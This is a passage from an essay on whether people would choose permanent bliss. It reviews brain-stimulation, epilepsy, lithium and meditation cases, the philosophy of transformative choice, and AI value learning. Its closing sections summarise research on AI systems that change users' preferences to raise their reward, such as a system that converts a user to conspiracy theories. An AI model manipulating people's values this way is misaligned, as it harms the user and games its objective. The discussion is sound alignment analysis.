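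James Olds and Peter Milner began the experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send a current into their own brains in the early 1950s, at McGill University in Montreal. According to *On ‘modified human agents’*, a rat that had received the current in a certain area went back to the place where it had happened, as if looking for more. The current clearly attracted the rats strongly, but rats can't report what they feel.

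Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began stimulating people's brains in the same decade. proto.life's *The Shocking Thing About the Brain* (2018) credits him with an early form of deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send pulses to a chosen part of the brain. Heath believed schizophrenia was a disorder of emotion. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reports that his patients felt pleasure when he stimulated the septal area, deep in the front of the brain. But the treatment did little for their illness, and infections and seizures were common at first.

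In 1963 Heath's group published an experiment on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight parts of his brain. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* describes how the researchers labelled the electrodes "rewarding" or "aversive" and gave the man a lever and a button, each of which switched on one electrode. They kept changing which electrodes the lever and button controlled. They modelled the experiment on studies in which electrical brain stimulation had predictably steered the behaviour of rats, dogs, monkeys and dolphins.

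Heath's most notorious patient was a 24-year-old gay man known as B-19, whom he tried to make heterosexual in 1970 with pleasurable brain stimulation. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* discusses the episode alongside the lobotomies and electric shocks that other doctors used for the same purpose. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reports that B-19 had consented and had repeatedly been hospitalized for suicidal depression, and that Heath had him attempt sex with a prostitute. By Heath's account, B-19 stimulated himself many hundreds of times in a session and protested when the experimenters disconnected him.

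Baumeister (2000) notes in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* that the press and the profession praised this work for almost twenty years, and sharp public criticism began only in the early 1970s. The abuses also weaken the evidence. Heath's patients depended on him for their care and knew what he hoped to see, and we know what they felt mainly from his own descriptions. Later doctors heard similar reports, so the patients probably did feel pleasure, but Heath's accounts are not a reliable guide to how much they felt or how freely they pressed the button.

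### The woman who asked for limits

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a better case, that of a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her right thalamus, which relays sensory signals, to relieve chronic pain. She could adjust the current herself, and she soon noticed that it also produced erotic sensations. According to the passage Mind Hacks quotes from the paper, she felt most pleasure with a continuous current at 75 per cent of the maximum and short bursts at full strength, though these bursts did not bring her to orgasm.

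At the worst times she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At high settings her heart sometimes raced. Portenoy and colleagues also found that the current weakened the left side of her body, dulled sensation there and impaired her verbal abilities. During the last two years of self-stimulation she had frequent anxiety attacks and was almost completely inactive.

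At times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but she demanded it back after a short break each time. A value learner would have trouble interpreting this record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she used the device on 495 occasions when she could have done something else, and asked someone to take it away on 5. If a system treats these as 500 equivalent choices, the usual choice formula with β at 1 puts stimulation 4.6 points above going without. But each plea concerned a much longer period than each use. If a use covered ten minutes and a plea covered a week, the 5 pleas concerned about ten times as many hours as the 495 uses.

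### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent much of his career showing that wanting and liking depend on partly separate processes in the brain. He needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on effort, so he used facial reactions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. Rats with almost no dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, like sugar without wanting it. They will starve in front of food, but they lick their lips as usual if someone puts sugar in their mouths.

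Wanting can also increase when liking does not. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein electrically stimulated a brain area in rats, which made them eat eagerly. If the stimulation had made the food taste better, the rats should have licked their lips more, but they didn't.

People can be in a similar state. The dopamine-imitating drugs that doctors prescribe for Parkinson's disease sometimes cause compulsive gambling or sexual behaviour. One patient in *A qualitative study exploring the clinical phenomenology and impact of hypersexuality* masturbated up to ten times a day. She said the release was exciting but didn't satisfy her, because it made her want more.

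Pressing a button may therefore show only wanting. If the current adds an amount *L* to how much a person likes the next minute and an amount *W* to how much she wants it, the choice formula with β at 1 gives

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{press})}{P(\text{don't press})} = L + W$$

The presses reveal only the sum of liking and craving. A value of 4.6 could be all liking, or it could come from a current that makes life 1 point worse and adds 5.6 points of craving. More presses won't separate the two, for the same reason that more holidays didn't separate pleasure from engagement in Ruth's record.

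The woman with the thalamic electrode described pleasure, so *L* was probably above zero, at least early on. Her pleas and anxiety suggest that *W* grew much larger. Such pleas are useful evidence because people who want something more than they like it may try to restrain themselves during a lull.

Wanting may also persist after pleasure fades. *Heroin and its metabolites* mentions a finding that morphine increased rats' self-stimulation, and that this effect did not wear off over several weeks of rising doses. But the permanent bliss offer promises lasting pleasure, so a procedure that gave Ruth thirty years of craving instead would not meet its terms, even if she fought hard to keep the effect.

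Self-stimulation also differs from permanent bliss in that it involves changes in the current. Mind Hacks mentions a 2005 report of a man with Parkinson's disease who discovered that switching his stimulator on and off gave him a sensation like morphine. The thalamic patient added bursts to a steady background of stimulation. So neither case shows how a person responds to pleasure that continues without change.

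### A patient who wanted to be a little happier

*How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) discusses whether doctors should let patients set their own level of happiness. Its example is a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and anxiety who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract in Nautilus from a book by the science journalist Lone Frank, describes what happened when the patient went to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery.

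The neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts, and the man rated his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10. At 1 volt his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8, and at 2 volts they were 3 and 6. At 4 volts his happiness reached 10 and his anxiety vanished. He smiled broadly and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts the feeling was "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7.

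They settled on 3 volts, which put both ratings near normal and spared the battery. The next day the man asked for a higher setting, because he felt he needed to be "a little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. He explained that permanent rapture might be unhealthy, and that people's moods need room to rise and fall so that good events can feel good. The man gave in, came to a few check-ups and then disappeared.

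This is better evidence of liking than any amount of button-pressing. The man had tried several settings, described his feelings, and made his request a day later in a fairly ordinary mood. He also didn't ask for the maximum, so his preferred level seems to have been between 3 and 5 volts. But the 5-volt setting brought back his anxiety, and he may have been avoiding that, so his request doesn't show that there was a limit to how much pleasure he wanted.

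His happiness also rose as his symptoms eased, so he may have been asking for relief. Damiaan Denys, a psychiatrist who treats OCD with deep brain stimulation, told a Dutch newspaper about a patient whose request is easier to interpret. At one setting she suddenly felt very happy, and she asked him to leave it there even though her compulsions had not improved. He switched the device off because he saw his job as relieving her complaints.

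Synofzik and colleagues found no convincing objection in principle to raising a healthy person's mood in this way, but they raised three practical ones. The same adjustment that lifts a patient's mood can also cause mania, there is no evidence that healthy people would benefit, and the treatment is expensive. Frank puts the cost at $20,000 for the device and $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation. The permanent bliss offer is safe by definition and could be free, but its terms provide no evidence that healthy people would benefit.

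### Lifting people out of depression

Most brain stimulation for mood aims at something more modest than bliss. The American neurologist Helen Mayberg targets area 25, a small region of the cortex that seemed overactive in her depressed patients. Nautilus describes her first operation, in Toronto in 2003. Nothing happened at the lowest contact on the electrode, even at 9 volts. At the next contact, with 6 volts, the patient felt a sudden great calm that lasted only while the current was on, and compared it to seeing the first shoots after a long winter.

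Mayberg says that she brings people from minus 10 to 0 and that the rest is up to them. The lasting improvement comes gradually over months and, in her account, has nothing to do with euphoria. One patient with a past drinking problem went home after the operation and waited to feel intoxicated, until Mayberg explained that there was nothing to wait for. She is wary of stimulating the reward system itself because she expects patients to "demand more and more current".

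Thomas Schläpfer, one of Synofzik's co-authors, takes the opposite view. He considers the loss of pleasure the central symptom of depression, and he stimulates the medial forebrain bundle, a pathway in the reward system. He says that he has never caused hypomania there and that too much current produces, at worst, a tingling like that from too much coffee. If he is right, doctors can restore people's capacity for pleasure without making them want more and more of it.

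Deep brain stimulation at other sites can also cause euphoria. *What's in a "smile?"* (2004) describes it in a patient with OCD, and *A case of mania following deep brain stimulation for obsessive compulsive disorder* describes it in a young woman who later had a manic episode. Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*, recorded it on video in a patient with Parkinson's disease. Some doctors think these reactions may help them choose settings. But the reactions that get published are the dramatic ones, and *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* reports that two-thirds of electrode contacts have no noticeable effect on mood.

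These trials are more informative about Owen than about Ruth. They show, as expected, that people in severe, lasting depression will undergo brain surgery for a chance of feeling normal. Going from normal to blissful is different, and only the OCD patients who liked a particular setting came close to asking for that. Researchers have also begun testing focused ultrasound as a treatment for depression. It can change activity deep in the brain without surgery, so if it proved safe and reliably pleasant, healthy volunteers could try it. Their behaviour would be much better evidence about people like Ruth.

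All of this stimulation can be stopped, which is partly why doctors value it. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* contrasts it with lobotomy and similar operations, whose harms surgeons could not undo. Some patients need that option. *Losing Meaning* lists reports of alienation, impulsiveness and "feeling like a robot" after stimulation, though it isn't clear how common these are or whether the stimulation causes them.

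### Seizures that patients would rather keep

In a rare form of epilepsy, seizures begin with bliss. *Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures* (Gschwind and Picard, 2016) collects 52 cases. Patients describe intense joy, a warm or velvety feeling through the body, unusual clarity, and a sense that time has stopped. One said the sensation was more intense than any drug could produce. Patients remain conscious during this opening phase, called an aura, but the seizure can progress to unconsciousness and convulsions.

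The aura arrives by itself, so patients can report the pleasure without our having to infer it from what they did to get it. Their behavior afterwards is also evidence. *Partial epilepsy with "ecstatic" seizures* (2003) examined 11 consecutive patients who had auras of ecstasy or pleasure. Eight wished to have seizures, five could bring them on, and four did not take their treatment as prescribed. Gschwind and Picard's table includes a 30-year-old woman who admitted cutting her dose to enhance her seizures, and a 25-year-old who induced seizures by sitting close to a television. Others could trigger an aura by recalling earlier ones.

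So some people will accept a risk of convulsions for a short period of bliss. But the figure of 8 out of 11 comes from a small sample, so the true share could be anywhere from about 43 to 90 per cent. The number of patients who neglected their treatment was only half the number who wished for seizures, and people neglect treatment for many reasons. *Ecstatic and gelastic seizures related to the hypothalamus* says only that such patients are "sometimes" reluctant to take medication.

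The auras are also very short. Picard (2023), in *Ecstatic or Mystical Experience through Epilepsy*, says they usually last from a few seconds to half a minute, and never as long as three minutes. Someone who had a 30-second aura every day for thirty years would spend less than four days in bliss. She could want every one of them and still be appalled at the idea of never coming out of one. Even half a minute is too much for some patients. One said the feeling grew until it became "unbearable" and he lost consciousness, and others felt anxiety mixed with the bliss.

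Detailed interviews persuaded Picard, a neurologist in Geneva who has identified about 30 such patients, that the aura begins with a feeling of certainty, as if everything were self-evident and made sense, and that the bliss follows from it. She had previously thought that the joy came first. She suspects that the seizure interrupts signals in the insula, a fold of cortex that helps the brain compare what it expects from the body with what it receives. The brain would then register no mismatch, and the person would feel no doubt.

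If this hypothesis is right and certainty is part of the state, anyone in it will feel sure that it is good, whether or not it is. One of Picard's patients stopped fearing death, and another, an atheist physicist, became a Christian. These changes may have been good for them, but a feeling of certainty produced by an electrical discharge isn't evidence that the person is right. The same doubt would apply to someone in permanent bliss who reported that she had chosen well.

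Doctors can sometimes produce these auras deliberately. Picard knows of at least six patients with ecstatic epilepsy in whom stimulating the upper front part of the insula reproduced the aura, though in many other patients it does not. Stimulation has also produced ecstatic experiences in a few people whose own seizures were not ecstatic. *Induction of ecstatic phenomena via insular direct electrical stimulation*, by Picard, Mulatti and colleagues, adds three such cases to the two already known. The patients were all undergoing tests before epilepsy surgery, so their cases don't show how often someone would choose the experience if she could have it at home.

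### Hypomania and lithium

Hypomania is a mild form of mania in which a person is unusually cheerful, energetic and confident for days or longer. Unlike a seizure, it lasts long enough to shape how a person lives. In 1980 Kay Redfield Jamison and colleagues asked patients what was good about their mood disorders. Those with bipolar disorder, who alternate between high and low periods, mentioned greater sensitivity, productivity, creativity, sociability and sexual intensity. Much of this list involves engaging with the world, so a person who misses her hypomania may miss the work and the company more than the feeling.

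Lithium prevents severe episodes of bipolar disorder, but it often has side effects that lead patients to stop taking it, so those who stop are not necessarily choosing to have their highs back. *Reasons for lithium discontinuation in men and women with bipolar disorder* used the records of 873 patients in northern Sweden, 54 per cent of whom had stopped taking lithium. Side effects such as diarrhoea and tremor played a part in 62 per cent of the 561 occasions when patients stopped, and psychiatric reasons in 44 per cent, with more than one reason on some occasions.

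The pattern is different among people who repeatedly stop taking lithium. *Reasons for discontinuing and restarting lithium multiple times* covers 123 patients in London, out of 2,888, who had stopped at least three times. Psychiatric reasons accounted for about three-quarters of the stops each time. These included feeling well, disagreeing with the diagnosis, and what doctors suspected was a lack of insight. Some of the patients suspected of lacking insight may have understood their illness and preferred life without lithium. More than four-fifths of the restarts followed a relapse.

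Patients who stop lithium because they feel well give little evidence of what they valued, since they may just see no reason to take a drug. Stopping also brings back the whole illness, including the depressions and a higher risk of suicide. So a patient who stays on lithium might still gladly take the highs if they came alone, which is close to what safe permanent bliss would be.

### Bliss at will

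Jhana is a Buddhist form of meditation in which concentration becomes so deep that ordinary experience fades. *The Spiral of Attention, Arousal, and Release* reports interviews in which meditators describe rapturous joy and deep calm in the early phases. Joy and calm help them keep their attention on the breath, and steady attention brings more of both. One meditator said the quick movements of thoughts and images disappear, leaving stillness.

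Brain imaging gives these descriptions some support. In *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation*, a meditator's visual, auditory and language areas were less active in jhana than at rest, as one would expect if awareness of the outside world dims and inner speech fades. The paper's subtitle calls the practice "self-stimulating a reward system", which invites comparison with the rats. A newer case study, *Within‐subject reliability of brain networks during advanced meditation*, scanned one person's brain many times with a more powerful machine. Yang, Potash and colleagues (2025) continue this work in *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*.

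Experienced practitioners commonly say that they can enter jhana when they choose and feel no compulsion to do so. If this is true, strong pleasure on demand need not lead to a life like that of the woman with the thalamic electrode. The reason may be that jhana brings liking with little extra wanting, or that entering it takes effort each time, unlike turning a dial. Brain scans of one skilled practitioner aren't enough to show which explanation is right, and the evidence that practitioners feel no compulsion is mainly their own reports.

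In the traditional order of the jhana stages, rapture is strongest at the start, then gives way to quiet contentment, and by the fourth stage equanimity has replaced pleasure. Practitioners regard the later stages as higher. So people who can apparently have as much bliss as they like often move on to something calmer, which is the best evidence in any of these cases that a person can feel she has had enough pleasure even when side effects don't force her to stop. But Buddhist teaching also warns against attachment to pleasure, and anyone who spends years learning jhana has probably taken some of that teaching to heart, so a hedonist with the same skill might stay at the first stage.

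### Comparing the cases

| Case | What they felt | What they did | Where it differs from the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats with a lever | Unknown, possibly only wanting | Pressed repeatedly and neglected themselves | Unsafe, and the current could stop |
| Heath's patients | Pleasure, by his account | Pressed, and at least one protested when it ended | Unsafe, brief, and under pressure from doctors |
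| Woman with a thalamic electrode | Erotic pleasure, later anxiety | Used it all day, but begged for limits | Unsafe, and under her own control |
| Man with OCD in Tübingen | Euphoria at 4 volts, too much at 5 | Asked to be "a little happier" | Risk of mania, and adjustable |
| Ecstatic epilepsy | Bliss and certainty, sometimes unbearable | 8 of 11 wished for seizures, and some induced them | Lasts seconds, with a risk of convulsions |
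| Hypomania | Elation, energy and confidence | Some stopped lithium, and most restarts followed a relapse | Ends, often in depression |
| Jhana | Rapture, then calm | By their own account, entered at will without compulsion | Ends with the session, and takes long training |

In nearly every row, people were strongly drawn to the pleasure, and in most rows something also limited it. But the offer of safe permanent bliss rules out most of these limits, such as the anxiety that stopped the man in Tübingen and the loss of consciousness that ended some of the auras. Only the meditators seem to have had enough of the pleasure itself, and they may have learned to want something else.

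The cases in the table also don't show that the strong pull is typical. Doctors are more likely to write up a patient who wears a sore into her finger than one who finds a setting pleasant and thinks no more about it. Nearly all the people in the table were ill, and several had been in pain or despair for years, so their present lives were more like Owen's than Ruth's. The meditators were the healthiest, but they had chosen the practice and kept at it, and nobody counts the people who found it dull and gave up.

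No one in the table gave up anything for good. They could all expect the pleasure to end or ask someone to end it, and the woman who asked for limits did so when she could bear to. Those who wanted more had already felt the pleasure, so their behaviour is better evidence about whether Ruth would want to stay in bliss than about whether she would choose to enter it. It supports the earlier suspicion that a week's trial would make her more likely to say yes, but it doesn't show whether the trial would do this by informing her or by changing her.

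The offer doesn't specify how much of ordinary life would remain, and the cases are more helpful on this question. The woman with the electrode became almost completely inactive. People in hypomania often do more than usual and see more of their friends. Meditators withdraw from the world during a session and return to it afterwards, while some patients with ecstatic seizures see their surroundings more vividly than ever but feel unable to move. Evidently, people's engagement during intense pleasure varies, depending largely on how the pleasure comes about. If Ruth weighs pleasure and engagement equally, whether she should accept depends on how much engagement she keeps. Her assistant should find out which of these conditions the procedure would most resemble before asking whether she wants bliss.

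## Whose judgement counts when the option changes the person

If Ruth had the procedure, she would almost certainly say afterwards that she had chosen well, and her assistant can already predict this. But her approval could be an effect of the procedure, because intense pleasure makes most things look good and the procedure may also change what she cares about.

Even if the assistant knew exactly what Ruth wants, it would still have to decide which judgement to follow, because the procedure would change her preferences. Today she gives pleasure and engagement equal weight, so she values bliss at 5 and her present life at 6. After the procedure she would care only about pleasure, and would value bliss at 10 and her old life at 6. The assistant could follow the person before the change, the person after it, an imaginary better-informed Ruth, or only verdicts on which the earlier and later Ruth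 agree.

### The person before

The argument for following present Ruth's judgement is that she is the one choosing. Nobody else can give up her body and her remaining years, and the blissful woman will exist only if she agrees. So if anyone has the authority to say yes or no, she does.

Ruth may not even regard the blissful woman as herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears that he will lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he does, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. If Ruth feels this way about a woman who would happily never see her mother again, forty years of bliss for that woman would not benefit Ruth.

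The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that a person in Ruth's position can't choose rationally, at least not in the usual way. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what she could learn in no other way and also changes her core preferences. Her main example is becoming a parent, and she also imagines a choice to become a vampire. She assumes that people make such choices by considering what each outcome would be like for them and how much they would value it. But nobody can know what a radically new experience is like before having it, or therefore give it a value in advance. A review of Paul's book *Transformative Experience* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* calls this "the argument from radical ignorance". The change in preferences adds a separate problem, because even someone who could foresee the experience would have to decide whether to value it by her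 old preferences or her new ones.

Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa replied with the example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that they can't describe, and it seems rational to look. This reply works better for bliss than for parenthood, since the offer guarantees that the experience is pleasant. But Ruth would give up her engagement for the experience, so she needs to know how good it is, not only that it is good. Paul answers that people who look in the box because of what others report aren't choosing on the basis of what the experience is like. She thinks the chooser has to supply the values herself in such a personal decision.

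Paul proposes that people can choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a would-be parent who decides this way ignores the child. Ruth would similarly be leaving her mother to satisfy her curiosity.

Richard Pettigrew takes up the problem of changing preferences. On a blog about his book, Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, says he wrote it after a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He proposes that a person should treat herself as a collective of past, present and future selves, and choose what scores best when she combines their values. If selves with Ruth's present values get a share *a* of the weight, and blissful selves get the rest, she should accept when

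$$5a + 10(1-a) > 6$$

which means when *a* is below 80 per cent. If she has always held her present values, and every year of a life of ninety-eight years counts equally, her fifty-eight years so far have about 59 per cent of the weight. She should therefore accept. If she cared only about engagement today, bliss would score 0 with her present self, the limit would be 40 per cent, and she should refuse.

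Paul objected in 2022 that this treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. She also doubts that we can compare the strength of different selves' preferences, and the result here depends heavily on that comparison. If a point on blissful Ruth's scale counted for only a tenth of a point on present Ruth's, the limit would fall from 80 to 29 per cent, and 59 per cent would be far too much. Pettigrew has a method for matching the scales, but it is an open question whether any such method works.

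Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who would prefer to be single if married and married if single. He concludes that how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it is irrelevant to what you should do. So the disapproval Ruth would feel towards bliss in later years if she refused it doesn't count against accepting it. That seems to favour the procedure, though her disapproval today might still count, because today is part of both her possible lives.

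The main objection to following a person's judgement from before the change is that it lets her earlier self rule over someone who no longer shares her values. Ruth may already know this problem from her Sundays with her mother. Suppose her mother wrote years ago that she wanted no treatment for infections once she could no longer recognise Ruth, but now enjoys her tea and her music. Many people would hesitate to let her die of pneumonia because of what she wrote. If the earlier judgement doesn't automatically decide her mother's case, we need a further argument for following it in Ruth's.

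### The person after

A simple argument also supports following blissful Ruth's judgement. A life is good or bad for the person who lives it, and only she knows what hers is like, so her judgement should be the best available.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein used a similar idea to defend nudges, policies that steer people towards a choice but leave them free to make another. They proposed that a nudge is acceptable if it makes people better off as judged by themselves. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses Paul and Sunstein's worry about this test. If the choice changes what a person values, she may approve of the nudge afterwards only because of that change.

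The same worry applies to bliss with more force, because any procedure that makes people approve of it will pass the test. If an operation left Ruth with a dull headache for life and a firm belief that it was the best thing she ever did, she would recommend it to everyone. Even if her approval of bliss came from real pleasure, the assistant would learn almost nothing from it about whether bliss was right for her. Suppose blissful people say they chose well 99 per cent of the time when bliss was right for them and 98 per cent of the time when it wasn't. An assistant that started with a 60 per cent probability that bliss was right for Ruth would move to 60.2 per cent on hearing her approve.

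Philosophers and economists know a milder form of this problem as adaptive preferences, which people adjust to fit what they can have. Jon Elster named a 1983 book on the subject after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Ruth, once blissful, would instead be content with a state she can't leave. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) points to feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work and family, and how readily they obey. A woman whose family never let her work may sincerely say that she wouldn't want to, but her contentment is weak evidence that the arrangement is good for her.

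The person may be just as certain to approve later if they refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of parents who must decide whether their very young deaf child should have a cochlear implant. Whatever they choose, they will come to love the child who grows up, and that child will find it hard to say that the other life would have been better. Ruth, too, would probably approve either way, so her later approval can't help her choose.

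Approval can count even when a treatment causes it. If doctors cured Owen's depression, he would be glad largely because he was no longer depressed, and most people would trust his judgement. After recovering, he could still complain about side effects, regret the cost, or say that another treatment would have been better. The terms of the offer don't specify whether Ruth, in her bliss, could criticise her choice in the same way. If she could say that she felt wonderful but had been wrong to leave her mother, her not saying so would be some evidence that she had chosen well.

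### A fully informed self

Perhaps the assistant should consult a wiser Ruth, rather than Ruth as she is before or after the change. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what she would want for her actual self if she were fully informed and reasoned without error. His example is a dehydrated traveller who craves milk, which would make him feel worse. If he knew this, he would want his actual self to want clear liquids instead.

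The argument is that many of our wants depend on mistakes, and that correcting the mistake behind a want makes it a better guide. So the best guide is the want that remains after we correct every mistake. This standard avoids one fault of the other two, because the informed Ruth isn't ignorant of bliss and doesn't have to live with the result.

To advise on bliss, however, she would have to know what it feels like. David Sobel objected in 1994 that a description of a life can't convey this, so she would have to live each possible life herself. If she lived them one after another, the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. She might forget each life before starting the next and then recover all the memories at the end. But it isn't obvious why anyone should trust a person who has just regained several lifetimes of memories at once.

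Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that even this might not be enough, because people need a certain character to appreciate a certain life. Ruth has to care about her mother as she does now to see what is good about visiting her, but she may have to stop caring to appreciate bliss fully. No single point of view contains both attitudes, and a being who could somehow take in both would be so unlike Ruth that it isn't clear why she should follow its advice.

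These objections apply when the information Ruth lacks is the experience itself. An adviser who remembers thirty years of bliss may simply crave more of it, and one without those memories knows little more than Ruth does. The objections don't apply to ordinary corrections, such as reminding Ruth that the pleasure won't fade.

### Agreement, all at once or in steps

A more cautious standard requires both the earlier and the later self to approve, on the grounds that each has some claim to be heard and neither can complain about an option she prefers. By this standard Ruth should refuse, since bliss is worth only 5 to her now. If Owen also weighs pleasure and engagement equally, he should accept, because bliss is worth 5 to him now and would be worth 10 to him afterwards, while his present life is worth 1 by either self's values.

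The standard leaves Ruth where she is, but perhaps she could reach agreement gradually. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested that people facing a huge, final change should try to make it less abrupt and keep a way back, as couples do when they live together before marrying. Love often changes people gradually, with no single coffee or dinner transforming anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether each small step could be rational when a single leap to the same place would not be.

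This can go wrong. Suppose each stage of a reversible treatment raises Ruth's pleasure, reduces her engagement, and makes her care more about pleasure.

| Stage | Pleasure and engagement | Weight she now puts on pleasure | Her rating of this stage | Her rating of the next stage | Rating by her original values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 6) | 50% | 6 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 2 | (8, 5) | 70% | 7.1 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
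| 3 | (9, 3) | 80% | 7.8 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | (10, 0) | 90% | 9 | none | 5 |

At every stage Ruth wants the next step, and after taking it she is glad she did. Yet she ends up in a life that her original self rates below the one she started with. She could go back at any time, but that protects her only while she might want to, and she never does.

By her original values, Ruth should have stopped at stage 2, which is better than her present life. A rule that also required the original Ruth's approval at each stage would stop her there, but it would give her earlier self a permanent veto, which is too strict for many good changes. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who set out to acquire a value they don't yet have, such as someone who wants to learn to appreciate wine. They are aiming at the new value from the start, though they have only a dim idea of what it is. The drift in the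 table is what Ruth asked for if she wanted to become someone who cares more about pleasure, but not if she only wanted to feel a little better.

### A model of preferences that a system can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the whole problem in mathematical form. In the standard model of an AI system's decisions, the system's actions change the state of the world, *s*, and a fixed reward function scores the results. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers whatever in her affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as *s*. Each θ has its own reward function, so the total reward over *H* steps is

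$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where *a* is the system's action, and somebody has to decide which θ to use at each step.

In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first Bob gives each step 10 points if the system leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. One exposure makes him a believer, and he then gives 100 points to being shown more and −100 to being left alone. If the system scores each step by the values Bob has at the time, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points, while leaving him alone for three steps earns 30. A system that looks three or more steps ahead will therefore convert him.

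Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version. It concerns a system that scores each moment by the values the person has at that moment. Under some simplifying conditions, a system that plans far enough ahead will permanently change her values if her average reward afterwards is higher than it could ever be before the change. Permanent bliss fits this description closely, since Ruth loses 1 point in the first year and gains 4 in every later year.

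They compare eight objectives in all. The table applies each one to Ruth and Owen, assuming that both weigh pleasure and engagement equally now, would still do so without the procedure, and would care only about pleasure after it.

| Objective | Values that score each step | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at the time | Accept | Accept |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Accept | Accept |
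| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | Refuse | Accept |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Refuse | Accept |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at the time, which the system may not alter | Refuse | Refuse |
| Myopic reward | Present values, looking only one step ahead | Refuse | Accept |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
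| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have, none of which may rate the result below inaction | Refuse | Accept |

Under most of these objectives, a system would refuse for Ruth, but Carroll and colleagues find a flaw in each. Final reward gives a system more reason to manipulate people than real-time reward does, because it ignores what those people thought beforehand. Initial reward can lock people into their starting values. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his values, the system will keep him one, and would convert him again if he recovered.

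Optimising initial reward can also make people miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. A system that serves his initial values makes him a poet and keeps him one, although he scores each later step at −10. Ruth's case is the reverse, because she would reject bliss beforehand and love it afterwards. A rule that always favours the earlier self therefore protects Ruth's present values but keeps Derek in a life he hates. Optimising natural shifts reward can also keep him a poet.

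Myopic systems still have incentives to influence people. Clickbait raises reward immediately and damages the user's trust only later, so a system that considers only the next step will choose it. Constrained real-time reward forbids all influence on values, good or bad, so it might rule out curing Owen's depression. Privileged reward requires someone to choose the right values. One candidate is a fully informed version of the person, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could become fully informed or reliably work out what such a person would want.

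ParetoUD is their own proposal, and resembles the requirement that the earlier and later selves agree. It can allow influence, but doing nothing always passes its test, and in many situations is the only option that does. It accepts the option for Owen, but if he could come to care only about engagement, the system would have to leave him in pain, as a worst-case planner does.

Carroll and colleagues then give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired she hates the nudges, but once she has energy she is glad of them and wants more. Most people feel that the trainer may well be right to nudge Diana and that the other system is wrong to convert Bob. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so no formula that uses only their mathematical structure can give both answers. If these intuitions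 are right, something outside the model makes the difference, such as whether the influence works through falsehoods or through something Diana can judge for herself. A designer would have to decide whether bliss is more like the exercise or the conspiracies, and more data about Ruth's reward function wouldn't answer that question.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran consider ParetoUD too conservative and argue that influence on preferences is normal and unavoidable. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five constraints. The person's different kinds of preference, from passing wants to lasting values, should not conflict too much. Her final self should endorse how things went. The system should not move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone, or make the factual beliefs behind them less accurate. When the system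 is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Permanent bliss would probably satisfy the requirement of inner harmony and certainly that of final endorsement, because the procedure produces both. It would probably violate the limit on influence, and it does badly on keeping options open because it is irreversible. If bliss came with false certainty, as Picard suspects ecstatic seizures do, it might also make her beliefs less accurate. The judgement about bliss therefore depends mostly on the constraints that the procedure can't meet through its own effects on her.

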